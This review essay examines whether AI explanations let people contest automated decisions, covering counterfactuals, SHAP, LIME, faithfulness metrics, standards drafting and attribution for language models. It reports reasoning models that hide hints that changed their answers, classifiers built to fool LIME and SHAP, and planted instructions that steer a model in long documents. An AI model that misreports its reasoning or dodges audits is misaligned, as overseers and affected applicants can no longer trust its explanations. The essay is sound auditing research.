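A loan applicant who thinks the lender made a mistake wants an explanation that helps her prove it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine how much common explanations can help her. They count a decision as correct if the lender would have reached it by applying its own threshold to her true chance of repaying, given her features. They also assume in her favour that her intuitions about lending are right.

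One such intuition is that two nearly identical people should get the same decision. If a counterfactual shows that the model would approve someone nearly identical to a person it rejected, one of the two decisions must be wrong. The theorem establishes only that much, because the explanation does not show which decision is wrong.

In one of their numerical examples, applicants differ in a single feature that runs from 0 to 1, and an applicant's true chance of repaying equals the feature's value. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%. Its model is badly wrong. The estimate is twice the feature's value below 0.5, and 2 minus twice the value at 0.5 and above.

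| Feature value | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

An applicant at 0.20 is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it at 0.26. She objects that so small a difference cannot matter. She is right that the lender has made an error, but the error is the approval at 0.26, so a corrected model would still refuse her.

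LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. For the applicant at 0.60, it shows a higher value lowering the estimate, when a higher value should raise it. The nearby estimates are therefore wrong, but every decision within 0.1 of that applicant is correct. Anchors do about as well as counterfactuals, and can show only that some nearby decision is wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision, such as a lender's refusal of a loan. The applicant may show that the lender used wrong data about her, or bring new facts that its model never considered. The third kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender could just as well have trained any of 100 models, and 30 of them would have approved her. At least 30 of the models must be wrong about her, since 70 are wrong if she should be approved and 30 if she should be refused.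 A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This assumes that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

### Which faulty decisions a counterfactual reveals

Huang and Grote (2026) apply a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, asking whether an explanation gives someone enough evidence to demand a review of a decision, even if not enough to overturn it. Whether an explanation meets this standard depends on what went wrong.

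Counterfactual explanations are most useful for challenging discrimination. If a job applicant learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white and everything else had stayed the same, she has grounds for a complaint, even if some smaller change would also have got her the interview. But the right counterfactual can be hard to find. A model might reject white women and black men but accept white men. A black woman would then find that changing only her race or only her sex makes no difference, and would need to test both changes together. With two yes-or-no characteristics, there are three combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

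A counterfactual can sometimes show that a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. But he can object only if he knows enough medicine to recognise that.

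Counterfactuals are a poor way to find clerical errors. If a bank has recorded the wrong debts for a mortgage applicant, she will notice only if the counterfactual happens to mention her debt-to-income ratio and she sees that her actual ratio is already low enough. The bank could find the error more easily and reliably by showing her the record and asking whether it is correct.

The discrimination case also suggests a limit to the informativeness theorems. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness a necessary condition for a good explanation. But "you would have got an interview had you been white" gives an applicant the particular comparison she needs. That is valuable evidence even if it tells her nothing about how a complex model treats a random sample of other people.

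Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker. The limit is needed because someone who asked too many questions might reconstruct the model or extract other people's data. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to have this kind of access, which resembles the repeated testing that worked well for Bilodeau and colleagues.

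### From a theorem to a clause in a standard

These theorems show that a rich class of models contains some on which the applicant's conclusions from SHAP would be false, but a given lender's model may not be one of them. Günther and colleagues say that explanations remain useful for debugging and for exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

There is some evidence that the failures also occur in trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues found them in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree of unlimited depth on 1,000 German credit records. It rejected an applicant for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, although a larger loan should be harder to get. However, the tree was right only 68% of the time. Because 70% of the people in the data were good risks, approving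 everyone would have been more accurate, and a lender that validated the tree properly would not have deployed it.

Worst cases matter more to a standards body than to a single lender, because a clause applies to every model that any firm uses under it. A clause that read only "the lender shall report SHAP values" would cover deep trees whose depth the applicant does not know, and she could learn nothing from SHAP values about how such a tree treats other people. The standards body could avoid this problem by adding conditions, either on the model, such as limited depth or smoothness, or on the explanation, such as proof that no closer counterfactual exists. A condition on the model would help the applicant only if the lender told her about it.

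The theorems do not supply the numbers that such a clause would need. Any depth limit makes SHAP informative in the formal sense, but the proof works by testing the tree on more people than it has leaves, which means more than eight people at depth 3 and more than a million at depth 20. Many credit models add up hundreds of small trees. The sum of 500 trees of depth 4 can behave like a single tree of depth 2,000, so limiting the depth of each tree would achieve little.

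Smoothness raises the same problem. Suppose a model's scores run from −1 to 1, with approval above 0, and a counterfactual scores 0.2. If the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, everyone within 0.1 of the counterfactual also gets approval. If it can change by up to 2,000 per unit, approval is guaranteed only within 0.0001. A clause would have to set a maximum rate of change and say how to measure distance between people.

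Strict limits don't always make a model less accurate. On the German credit data, a tree of depth 3 was right 73% of the time, more often than the deep tree. This is only one small dataset, and limits may reduce accuracy where the patterns are more complicated.

### Whether a capable model could meet the conditions

This kind of depth limit does not apply to a large language model, because it is not a decision tree. Smoothness is more promising for some neural networks. Günther and colleagues cite researchers who trained image networks with a strict limit on how fast the output can change, and who argue that these networks are easier to explain.

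Such a limit seems hard to apply to text. Adding the word "not" to a sentence in a loan file is a tiny change by most measures, but a good model should react strongly to it. Developers could instead measure the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, but an applicant could not tell from that distance which rewordings of her file are safe. Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future research, so nobody has yet shown that their theorems apply to these models, or that a capable model could meet comparable conditions.

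*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) derives a more general limit from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Its inequality links the complexity of a system's environment, the system's performance, and the readability and faithfulness of its explanations. A system that performs well in a complex environment must contain a lot of information, and a completely faithful explanation has to reflect all of it, which makes the explanation too long to understand. Keeping the explanation readable therefore means giving up either some performance or complete faithfulness. The result does not rule out a partial explanation that correctly identifies the factor behind one decision, which is often all that an applicant needs.

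A lender could avoid part of the problem by using a language model only to extract figures from the applicant's file and having a shallow tree make the decision. A clause with a depth limit would then apply to the tree, and the SHAP values would be informative about it. But they would not reveal whether the language model had misread a payslip, so the lender would still need to show the applicant the extracted figures and let her correct them.

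## Tests of the metrics that score explanations

A standards body that took these theorems seriously could leave the choice of explanation method open and require every explanation to pass a test of faithfulness, but it would then need to choose a metric. Firms need one too, because explanation methods often disagree. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows a neural network predicting that a patient has diabetes. According to SHAP, the patient's body mass index counts against that prediction, but according to LIME it counts in favour.

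If a standard specifies a metric, every firm that follows the standard will use that metric to settle such cases. Researchers have tested many of the candidate metrics, and the results give little reason to standardize any of them for language models yet.

### Three metrics on one small model

Let s be the model's score in favour of the decision, such as the strength of a lender's case for refusing a loan. Two common metrics apply to explanations that name a set of features:

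- Sufficiency = s(full input) − s(input with only the named features)
- Comprehensiveness = s(full input) − s(input without the named features)

Confusingly, a good explanation has a low sufficiency value, meaning that the named features alone almost reproduce the original score. It also has a high comprehensiveness value, because removing the features that drove the decision should lower that score.

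A third metric, infidelity, applies to feature attributions. The tester subtracts some amount I from the input x. The attribution φ predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, which is each feature's attribution multiplied by the change in that feature, all added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over many changes, so low values are good:

- Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

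Shanklin and colleagues built a model on which each metric gives its best score to a different explanation. The model's four features, each present or absent, can stand for warning signs A, B, C and D in a loan application. An applicant with all four signs scores 20, and the lender refuses her.

| Signs present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 20 |
| B and C | 7 |
| C and D | 6 |
| A and D | 5 |
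| A and B | 1 |

Suppose one explanation names B and C and another names C and D. Keeping only B and C gives a score of 7, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Keeping only C and D gives a score of 6 and a sufficiency of 14, so the explanation naming B and C is slightly better. For comprehensiveness, we remove the named signs instead. Without B and C, the applicant has A and D and scores 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. Without C and D, she scores 1 and comprehensiveness is 19, so the explanation naming C and D is better on this metric.

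We measure infidelity by removing one sign at a time. The score falls by 12 without A, by 3 without B, by 2 without C and by 1 without D. An attribution with these values has no error, but it ranks A and B highest, and they do worst on both of the other metrics.

| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Top two signs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
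|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Sign A matters a lot when the other three are present, but A and B on their own provide almost no support for refusal. Each explanation gets something right about the model. A clause requiring a comprehensiveness of at least 16 would accept only the explanation naming C and D, while a clause requiring a sufficiency of 13 or less would accept only the explanation naming B and C.

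### What each metric takes for granted

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in a common form and found that the designers of each had to choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, what to count as agreement between the explanation and the model's response, and how to combine the results.

The metrics use widely different comparisons. To calculate comprehensiveness, a tester deletes the features that the explanation names. Insertion, a metric for images, starts from a blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels. The metrics also differ in what counts as agreement. Comprehensiveness rewards only a fall in the model's score, whereas PGI ("prediction gap on important features") rewards any change, up or down, when the tester adds random noise to the highest-ranked features.

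How a metric combines results can matter just as much. Infidelity averages squared errors, while faithfulness correlation measures how closely the predicted changes rise and fall with the actual ones. If we double the first attribution in the table to 24, 6, 4 and 2 and remove one sign at a time, its correlation with the actual changes is still perfect, but its infidelity rises from 0 to 39.5, worse than any explanation in the table. The doubled figures are badly wrong if the lender tells the applicant how many points she lost for each sign, but fine if it tells her only the signs' order of importance.

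Disagreements like these have led some researchers to lose confidence in the metrics. Shanklin and colleagues quote one team's view that some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", but they themselves attribute the disagreements to an ambiguity in the word "faithful". An explanation that names B and C could mean that the refusal depended on those signs, or that those signs would have been enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests the first meaning and sufficiency the second, so more accurate measurement would not remove the disagreement. Someone has to decide which meaning is intended from the purpose of the explanation, as with the reasons in a credit notice.

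This is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which measure different things even when calculated perfectly. But some disagreement probably comes from bad measurement. If a tester deletes half the words in a bank statement, the remaining text may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's score may fall because the text is strange. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by requiring a faithful attribution to predict the effects of a stated family of input changes within a stated tolerance, and requiring the model's training to have prepared it for inputs changed in that way. A tester could then hide words from a model that was trained on texts with hidden words. A standard could adopt this definition only for models trained in this way.

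### The older tests, from 2018 to 2021

The best-known tests of explanation methods are dated: they used image classifiers and small models of tabular data, and none involved anything like a current language model. They are still useful because they show how both people and metrics can fail to detect a bad explanation.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the kind of test that FDA researchers later ran on mammogram heatmaps. In one test, they replaced the learned parameters of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they trained a new network on data with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise which label went with which image and did no better than guessing on new images. A heatmap passes either test if it differs from the one produced for the original network.

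Plain gradients and the GradCAM method passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their heatmaps barely changed no matter how much of the network was random. People had found these heatmaps convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods that ignored the network's parameters had scored very well on other metrics. Heatmaps that barely depended on the model would therefore have met a standard based on one of those metrics.

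*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the task. Its experiments used images containing more than one object and networks trained to recognise only one of them, so an accurate heatmap had to highlight that object. Guided Backpropagation did this and passed the modified tests. If a standards body had made the 2018 tests compulsory in 2019, firms would have had to give up Guided Backpropagation, which may work for some tasks, and the grounds for the ban would have been in dispute by 2021.

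In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) examined how a dishonest firm could fool these two explanation methods. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of real cases, many of which do not look like real people. They trained a detector to tell real cases from altered ones and built it into a classifier. The classifier decided purely on race or gender when the input looked real, and used a harmless feature when it looked altered.

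Slack and colleagues tried this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In the loan data, the classifier classified real applicants by gender alone, but altered copies of their records by the loan rate as a percentage of income. The researchers report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any of the test cases.

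Later work has not closed this gap. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that researchers have proved a firm can make an unfair model look fair, even when everyone can see its predictions, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

A pass mark for fidelity may not help either. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) studied simple models used to explain complex ones, where fidelity is how closely the simple model's decisions match those of the complex one. It showed that a simple model can match closely and still look fairer than the model it explains, even for people whose cases were not used to build it. A firm could therefore choose whichever passing explanation makes it look best.

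### Tests with planted reasons

Researchers can test a metric without knowing the true reason for a model's output by checking whether it scores real explanations above random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better than the other metrics in a 2022 comparison of this kind. This is evidence in their favour, but random explanations are easy to distinguish from real ones. An explanation that misleads an applicant is more likely to name something closely related to the real reason than something random.

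More recently, Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the deceptive classifiers from 2019, so they knew that each one judged real cases by race or gender alone. They wrote some explanations that named the true feature and others that named a decoy, and checked which scored higher. PGI failed in three of the ten tests. A companion metric, PGU, failed in seven. It adds noise to the features that the explanation ranks lowest and gives a higher score when the prediction changes less.

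In one of the lending tests, PGI gave 0.032 to explanations naming gender, the true reason, and 0.148 to explanations naming the decoy. PGI has the same weakness as LIME, because adding noise produces inputs that don't look like real applicants, and on those inputs the classifier uses the decoy instead of gender. Rawal and colleagues also point out that a tester can define the noise so that PGI reproduces SHAP or LIME exactly, which gives that method a perfect score. A standard that prescribed PGI with that kind of noise would in effect prescribe SHAP or LIME.

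The same team had proposed its own metric, AXE, in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025). AXE uses only real cases. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the people most similar to the applicant on those features, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about her. AXE passed all ten tests. In the lending test that PGI failed, AXE gave gender a score of 1.00 and the decoy 0.68.

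These tests suit AXE well because a single feature determined every decision, so that feature was bound to predict the decisions almost perfectly. The decoy's score of 0.68 is about what someone would get by always guessing the more common decision, since 69% of the people in the loan data are men.

AXE has the same weakness as the behavioural accuracy defined in TS 6254, because it can give a high score to an explanation naming a feature that predicts a decision without causing it. For the earlier model that decided by postcode alone, AXE would give about 0.90 to an explanation naming savings and 1.00 to one naming postcode. This ranking is correct, but a clause with a pass mark of 0.85 would accept both explanations.

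In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited two copies of a language model to contain different false facts, so that both would give the same answer for different reasons. In one example, the first copy was edited to say that Rihanna is a researcher and the second that she is a lawyer. Both answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which random scoring would do half the time.

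Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. No metric beat chance on every task with both models. The most reliable one, which rewords the model's chain of thought and checks that the answer stays the same, did significantly better than chance in five of eight measurements. Another replaces the chain of thought with dots and treats a large effect on the answer as a sign of faithfulness. On the fact-checking task, it ranked 82% of the pairs correctly for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma. If a standards body had adopted this metric after testing it on Qwen, firms using Gemma would have got worse-than-chance results on that task.

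Some of the low scores have less worrying causes. Two metrics ranked fewer than 8% of the pairs correctly in every test, probably because they give only yes-or-no verdicts. Both explanations in a pair often get the same verdict, and a tie counts as a failure. Four of the other metrics did much better in versions with graded scores than in yes-or-no versions. On a task involving analogies, the editing seems to have worked badly, so the planted reason may not have been the real one.

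But the editing worked well for fact-checking, and the metrics were inconsistent there too. Zaman and Srivastava also tried some of the metrics on versions of Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters and found no clear improvement with size. Current reasoning models are far more capable than any of these, and the metrics might do better or worse on them.

A firm could also exploit metrics this inconsistent. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to four language models' written explanations on a set of commonsense questions. The metrics disagreed on 48% of the items on average, about as often as two coin tosses would, with a range from 36% for one model to 54% for another. In roughly seven out of ten disagreements, the same metric judged the explanation faithful, so a firm free to choose between them would know which one to report.

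### Where plausibility enters

A very common way to score an explanation is to compare it with a reference that shows what the right explanation would be. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues lists 119 publications for this group of metrics, more than for any of the other 40 groups, and classes it under both plausibility and faithfulness. The reference may come from artificial data, in which researchers have decided which features determine the answer, but it often comes from people who have marked the words or the part of an image that they consider relevant.

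People's markings show how a person would justify the answer, so an explanation that matches them can still be wrong about the model. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that metrics based on such markings tend to reflect plausibility, and cite evidence that highlighting the centre of every picture can score well on them. The edge detector from 2018 would probably score reasonably well too, because it traces the outlines of objects.

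References from artificial data are better, but a model may reach the right answer by a different method from the one in the reference. Rawal and colleagues object that with a fixed reference, the same explanation scores best for every model. If one lender's model relies on income and another's relies on postcode, but the two make almost identical decisions, the same explanation would score best for both under a metric with a single reference.

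Drafters may find overlap attractive because it is easy to calculate and describe to a committee. A rigorous-looking clause requiring that "the heatmap shall cover at least 80% of the area marked by radiologists" would reject a heatmap that reveals a model is using the patient information printed at the edge of a scan.

Drafters of a clause on language models have far fewer metrics to choose from. Dembinsky and colleagues found only two of the 41 groups of metrics applied to written explanations in published work, though they think testers could adapt another 15.

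### A compliance score for the AI Act

Metrics score particular explanations, but whole methods can also be scored. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten methods by how well each suits the Act's explanation duties. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, and the legal expert among them worked out which properties each provision requires.

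Sovrano and colleagues read Article 86, the right of an affected person to an explanation, as requiring five of these properties. An explanation should include all relevant features and no irrelevant ones (together, faithfulness), be stable across similar cases and resist manipulation (together, robustness), and be short. Resistance to manipulation counts for half as much as stability because they consider it only partly required.

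They divide each rating by 5, take weighted averages for faithfulness, robustness and brevity, and then average the three results. SHAP has two ratings of 5 for faithfulness, two of 4 for robustness and one of 3 for brevity, so it scores (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.80. Anchors is second, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build if-then rules, is third.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Article 86 score |
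|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| SHAP with both faithfulness ratings lowered to 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

SHAP's lead depends on its two ratings of 5. If we lower both to 3, it falls just below Anchors and level with RuleSHAP. One reason to lower them is that even exact Shapley values can give all the credit to a feature that is irrelevant in the case at hand. SHAP also has a 4 for resisting manipulation, although researchers fooled it in the 2019 experiments. If we also lower that rating to 1, the same as LIME's, SHAP scores 0.60 and drops to fifth place.

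Anchors ranks second despite getting the lowest possible rating for stability, because its full marks for brevity offset that rating. This seems wrong for a legal test. If an applicant's explanation changes from one run of the software to the next, its brevity does not make up for that.

Sovrano and colleagues report that they asked ChatGPT for initial ratings, then checked these against the literature and changed every one. They rated the methods relative to each other, so a rating is meaningful only within that list. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not vary the ratings, although changes to these could easily change the ranking.

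Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores "should not be interpreted as proof of legal compliance". But SHAP comes first in their rankings for Articles 13 and 14 and for Article 11, and a busy compliance officer may read only the rankings. The list of candidates also favours established methods. They focused on methods that at least 10 of 30 surveys had cited, and only on those that work with any kind of model, which excludes internal interpretability. The paper has no legal force, but if an auditor copied its rankings into a checklist, a few expert ratings would make SHAP the safe choice.

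### Whether to fix a metric

There is still a good case for requiring every firm to report the same metric. Otherwise, each firm can choose the metric that makes its explanations look best, and nobody can compare two lenders' explanations, or one lender's from year to year. A required metric also lets an examiner repeat the calculation and catch a firm that has misreported the result.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) explain in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* why a free choice is dangerous when the firm and the recipient have opposing interests. They argue that a model's decision has no unique true explanation, even if we consider only the features that the model uses. The firm wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the recipient nor an examiner can contest. Because so many explanations are defensible, the firm can find one that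 suits it without tricking any explanation method.

For the applicant with four warning signs, for example, a lender under no rule could name any of the three pairs of signs and cite a published metric in support. If a standard required the highest comprehensiveness, the lender would have to name the pair C and D, which scores highest of the three.

Under a fixed metric, the lender would still choose the model and, unless the standard specified them, the values that replace the deleted features. The lender would also know the test in advance. Dembinsky and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. For example, software that searches for counterfactuals often tries to keep them close to the original case, so a metric that rewards closeness is no longer an independent check on the result.

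Even if a decision has many defensible explanations and no unique true one, a metric can still measure whether individual statements in an explanation are true. For example, an examiner with access to the lender's model can check whether it would have reached a different decision with another postcode.

A drafter would therefore do better to start from the claim in the explanation. If a lender says a refusal depended on two factors, the clause should require a test that changes those factors and leaves the rest alone. If the lender says the two factors were enough for a refusal, the test should keep them and change the rest. In both cases the clause has to specify the replacement values, how large a change in the score counts, and how to combine results across applicants. The examiner should choose some of the comparisons, from real cases where possible, because a firm that knows all the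 test inputs can build a model that behaves well on them.

Faithfulness should also have its own minimum score, so that a firm cannot compensate for an unfaithful explanation by making it short or stable. If a standard includes overlap with human annotations, it should report the result as plausibility. Randomisation tests are useful as a warning. A heatmap that stays the same after the network's weights are randomised needs investigating, but one that changes may still be wrong about the model.

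Before a standard requires a metric, its drafters should check how well the metric has performed in tests with planted reasons, on the kind of model the requirement covers. For credit models with tabular data, AXE is a reasonable candidate, though it needs harder tests in which several features act together. For the written explanations of language models, none of the seven metrics that Zaman and Srivastava tested would qualify. A standard could require developers to publish their results on several of these metrics without setting a pass mark. If developers also published how the metrics performed on planted reasons, a later committee would have the evidence to decide whether to set a pass mark for any of them.

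## Experiments on explanations of large language models

A lender whose language model reads an applicant's whole file can explain a refusal in three ways. It can score each part of the file by its effect on the output, pass on the reasons the model wrote, or have someone examine the model's internal activity. ISO/IEC TS 6254 has headings on post hoc methods and generated rationales, which fit the first two. Researchers have tested all three on language models, but seldom on the newest ones.

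### What a score means for a piece of text

SHAP divides a number among features, but a language model returns text, so someone first has to convert the text into a number. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) removed parts of a prompt, ran the model again and measured how close in meaning the new answer was to the original. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used the probability that the model would produce its original answer word for word.

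These two measures can give different explanations. Suppose a lender's model writes "Refuse: savings too low", but writes "Refuse: income too low" when the bank statement is removed. The bank statement gets a low score on the first measure because the two answers are fairly close in meaning, but a high score on the second because the original wording is very unlikely without it. Neither measure is designed to show whether the lender would still have refused the applicant, which is what she wants to know.

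Long texts also produce many scores. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each output token can have its own set of scores, as in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that read images as well as text. If a model wrote a 500-token letter from a 2,000-token file, scoring every input token for each output token would give a million scores.

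Nobody can read a million scores, so software condenses them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores between each pair of sentences. Averaging is sensible, but it can hide a decisive word. If the word "not" scores 10 in a 20-word sentence and the other words score 0, the sentence averages 0.5 and ranks below one in which every word scores 1.

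Another problem is that most language models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Naudot and colleagues proved that Shapley values may then fail to add up to the gap they are supposed to explain. In the earlier loan table, the expected score of someone known only to have low income was 50. The calculation uses that figure twice, once to find the value for income and once for savings. If a language model returned 50 the first time and 52 the second, the Shapley values would be −12 and −19, which add up to −31 although the gap is −30.

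Storing the first result and reusing it restores the correct sum, but Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make a model look more consistent than it is. If a model would refuse an applicant on six runs out of ten, she would get an explanation of one run, with no indication that another run might have accepted her.

### The cost of an accurate score

Computing exact Shapley values takes 1,024 runs of the model for a prompt with ten parts and over a billion for one with 30. Naudot and colleagues used short lists of symptoms and a small commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini. They also tried a much faster shortcut that considers only three neighbouring symptoms at a time, but its values need not add up to the symptoms' total effect on the output, and two equally important symptoms can get different scores. If a clause required "Shapley values" for a long prompt, firms would have to approximate them,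 and the approximations have different guarantees.

Wang and colleagues tested explanation methods on documents of more realistic length, averaging between about 10,600 and 18,400 words. They planted an instruction in five places, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. They cut each document into 100-word passages and asked each method to name the five most responsible for the output. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion parameters and ran on a server with four data-centre processors.

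| Method | Share of named passages that were correct | Time per output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 5–8% | 7–11 seconds |
| Asking the model to cite passages | 21–25% | 2–3 seconds |
| Removing one passage at a time | 17–21% | 3–8 minutes |
| Trying each passage alone | 94–98% | 4–5 seconds |
| Shapley values from 5 random orders | 68–79% | 7–17 minutes |
| ContextCite, a version of LIME | 72–90% | 6–11 minutes |
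| Shapley values from 20 random orders | 93–98% | 28–71 minutes |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 6–11 minutes |

Removing one passage at a time failed because the other four copies of the instruction still produced the wrong answer. Loan files also repeat information. Low savings may appear in a bank statement, on the application form and in an adviser's note, so removing any one mention may not change the answer.

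Trying each passage alone worked well only because each copy of the instruction was enough by itself. In another test, two planted passages misled GPT-4o mini only in combination. Trying each passage alone found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. TracLLM starts with large groups of passages, then repeatedly scores the groups, discards the weaker half and splits the rest until only single passages remain.

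These results show that attribution can find the cause of an output in a long text, but a planted instruction is an unusually obvious cause. A refusal that depended on the general impression left by 40 pages of statements would be harder to trace, and nobody could check whether the attribution was correct. Attribution also takes more computation on reasoning models, as Naudot and colleagues point out, because the model may write a long chain of thought on every run.

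*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) presents a faster explanation method and tests it with versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a flaw in tests that alter the input according to a method's scores. One method can look more faithful than another merely because its scores lead the tester to leave more of the text for the model. The paper proposes comparing methods only when they keep the same amount of text.

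### Reasons that are not in the file

A language model also draws on what it learned in training, which is not in the applicant's file. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested how four attribution methods deal with this knowledge. They gave models cybersecurity questions along with passages that helped answer them. They then trained the models further on documents containing some of the same information and ran the attribution methods again.

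The same passages ranked differently after training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the rankings before and after was between 0.34 and 0.56. Trinh and colleagues also checked whether the scores could distinguish passages that were new to the model from those whose content it had learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This held for Llama 3 8B and for two Qwen3 models, the larger with 32 billion parameters.

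Trinh and colleagues call these attributions unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer can get a low score if the model has already learned its content. A lender could rightly reply that the score is correct, since removing the passage would not have changed the answer, but this is a poor reason to use the score as an explanation. Suppose the lender's file on an applicant includes a report on default rates in her district, and the model had already learned those rates. The report would get a score near zero, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect that the rates counted against her.

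Common faithfulness metrics don't detect this failure because they also work by removing text. Trinh and colleagues point out that these metrics favour methods built on the same principle. ContextCite scored 0.97 out of 1 on one such metric with Llama 3 and a set of ordinary questions, yet the agreement between its rankings before and after the extra training was only 0.42. If a standard adopted one of these metrics, ContextCite would score very well and the problem would go undetected.

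*TokenShapley* (2025) reported that its method improved accuracy by 11 to 23% on two sets of questions. But a year later, Trinh and colleagues found that the method came last on the metric that ContextCite did so well on, for all three models and all three main datasets. It did give the most consistent rankings on the two smaller models, so how it compares with other methods depends on the test.

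None of these experiments used a model close to the current frontier. The methods failed for clear reasons, such as repetition and prior knowledge. A more capable model presumably has more prior knowledge, which is a reason to expect the same problem in newer models, but nobody has measured how large it is in them.

### Stated reasons and the hint test

Researchers can also test a model's stated reasons by planting the real one. The standard design has four steps:

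1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model now answers D, count the hint as the cause of the change.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which the text acknowledges the hint. The test leaves out questions on which the model ignores the hint, because the model is neither faithful nor unfaithful on them.

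Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that models gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the planted cue. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied it to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint 70% of the time overall, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79% when the hint was a supposedly leaked answer key, 54% when it was the professor's opinion, and 36% when it was a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

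The last two are closer to what happens in an office. A loan officer might write "I'd lean towards refusing this one" at the top of a file, or the file might record that the same model refused the applicant last year. Based on these results, a model's reasoning is least likely to reveal influences like these.

The rates also depend on how the texts are judged. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each text showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale words first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the first procedure gave a rate of 68% and the second 99%. For hints about a professor, the rates across all models were 54% and 97%, presumably because a text can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion determined the answer. If a standard set a pass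 mark of 90%, Qwen3.5-27B would fail under the first procedure and pass under the second.

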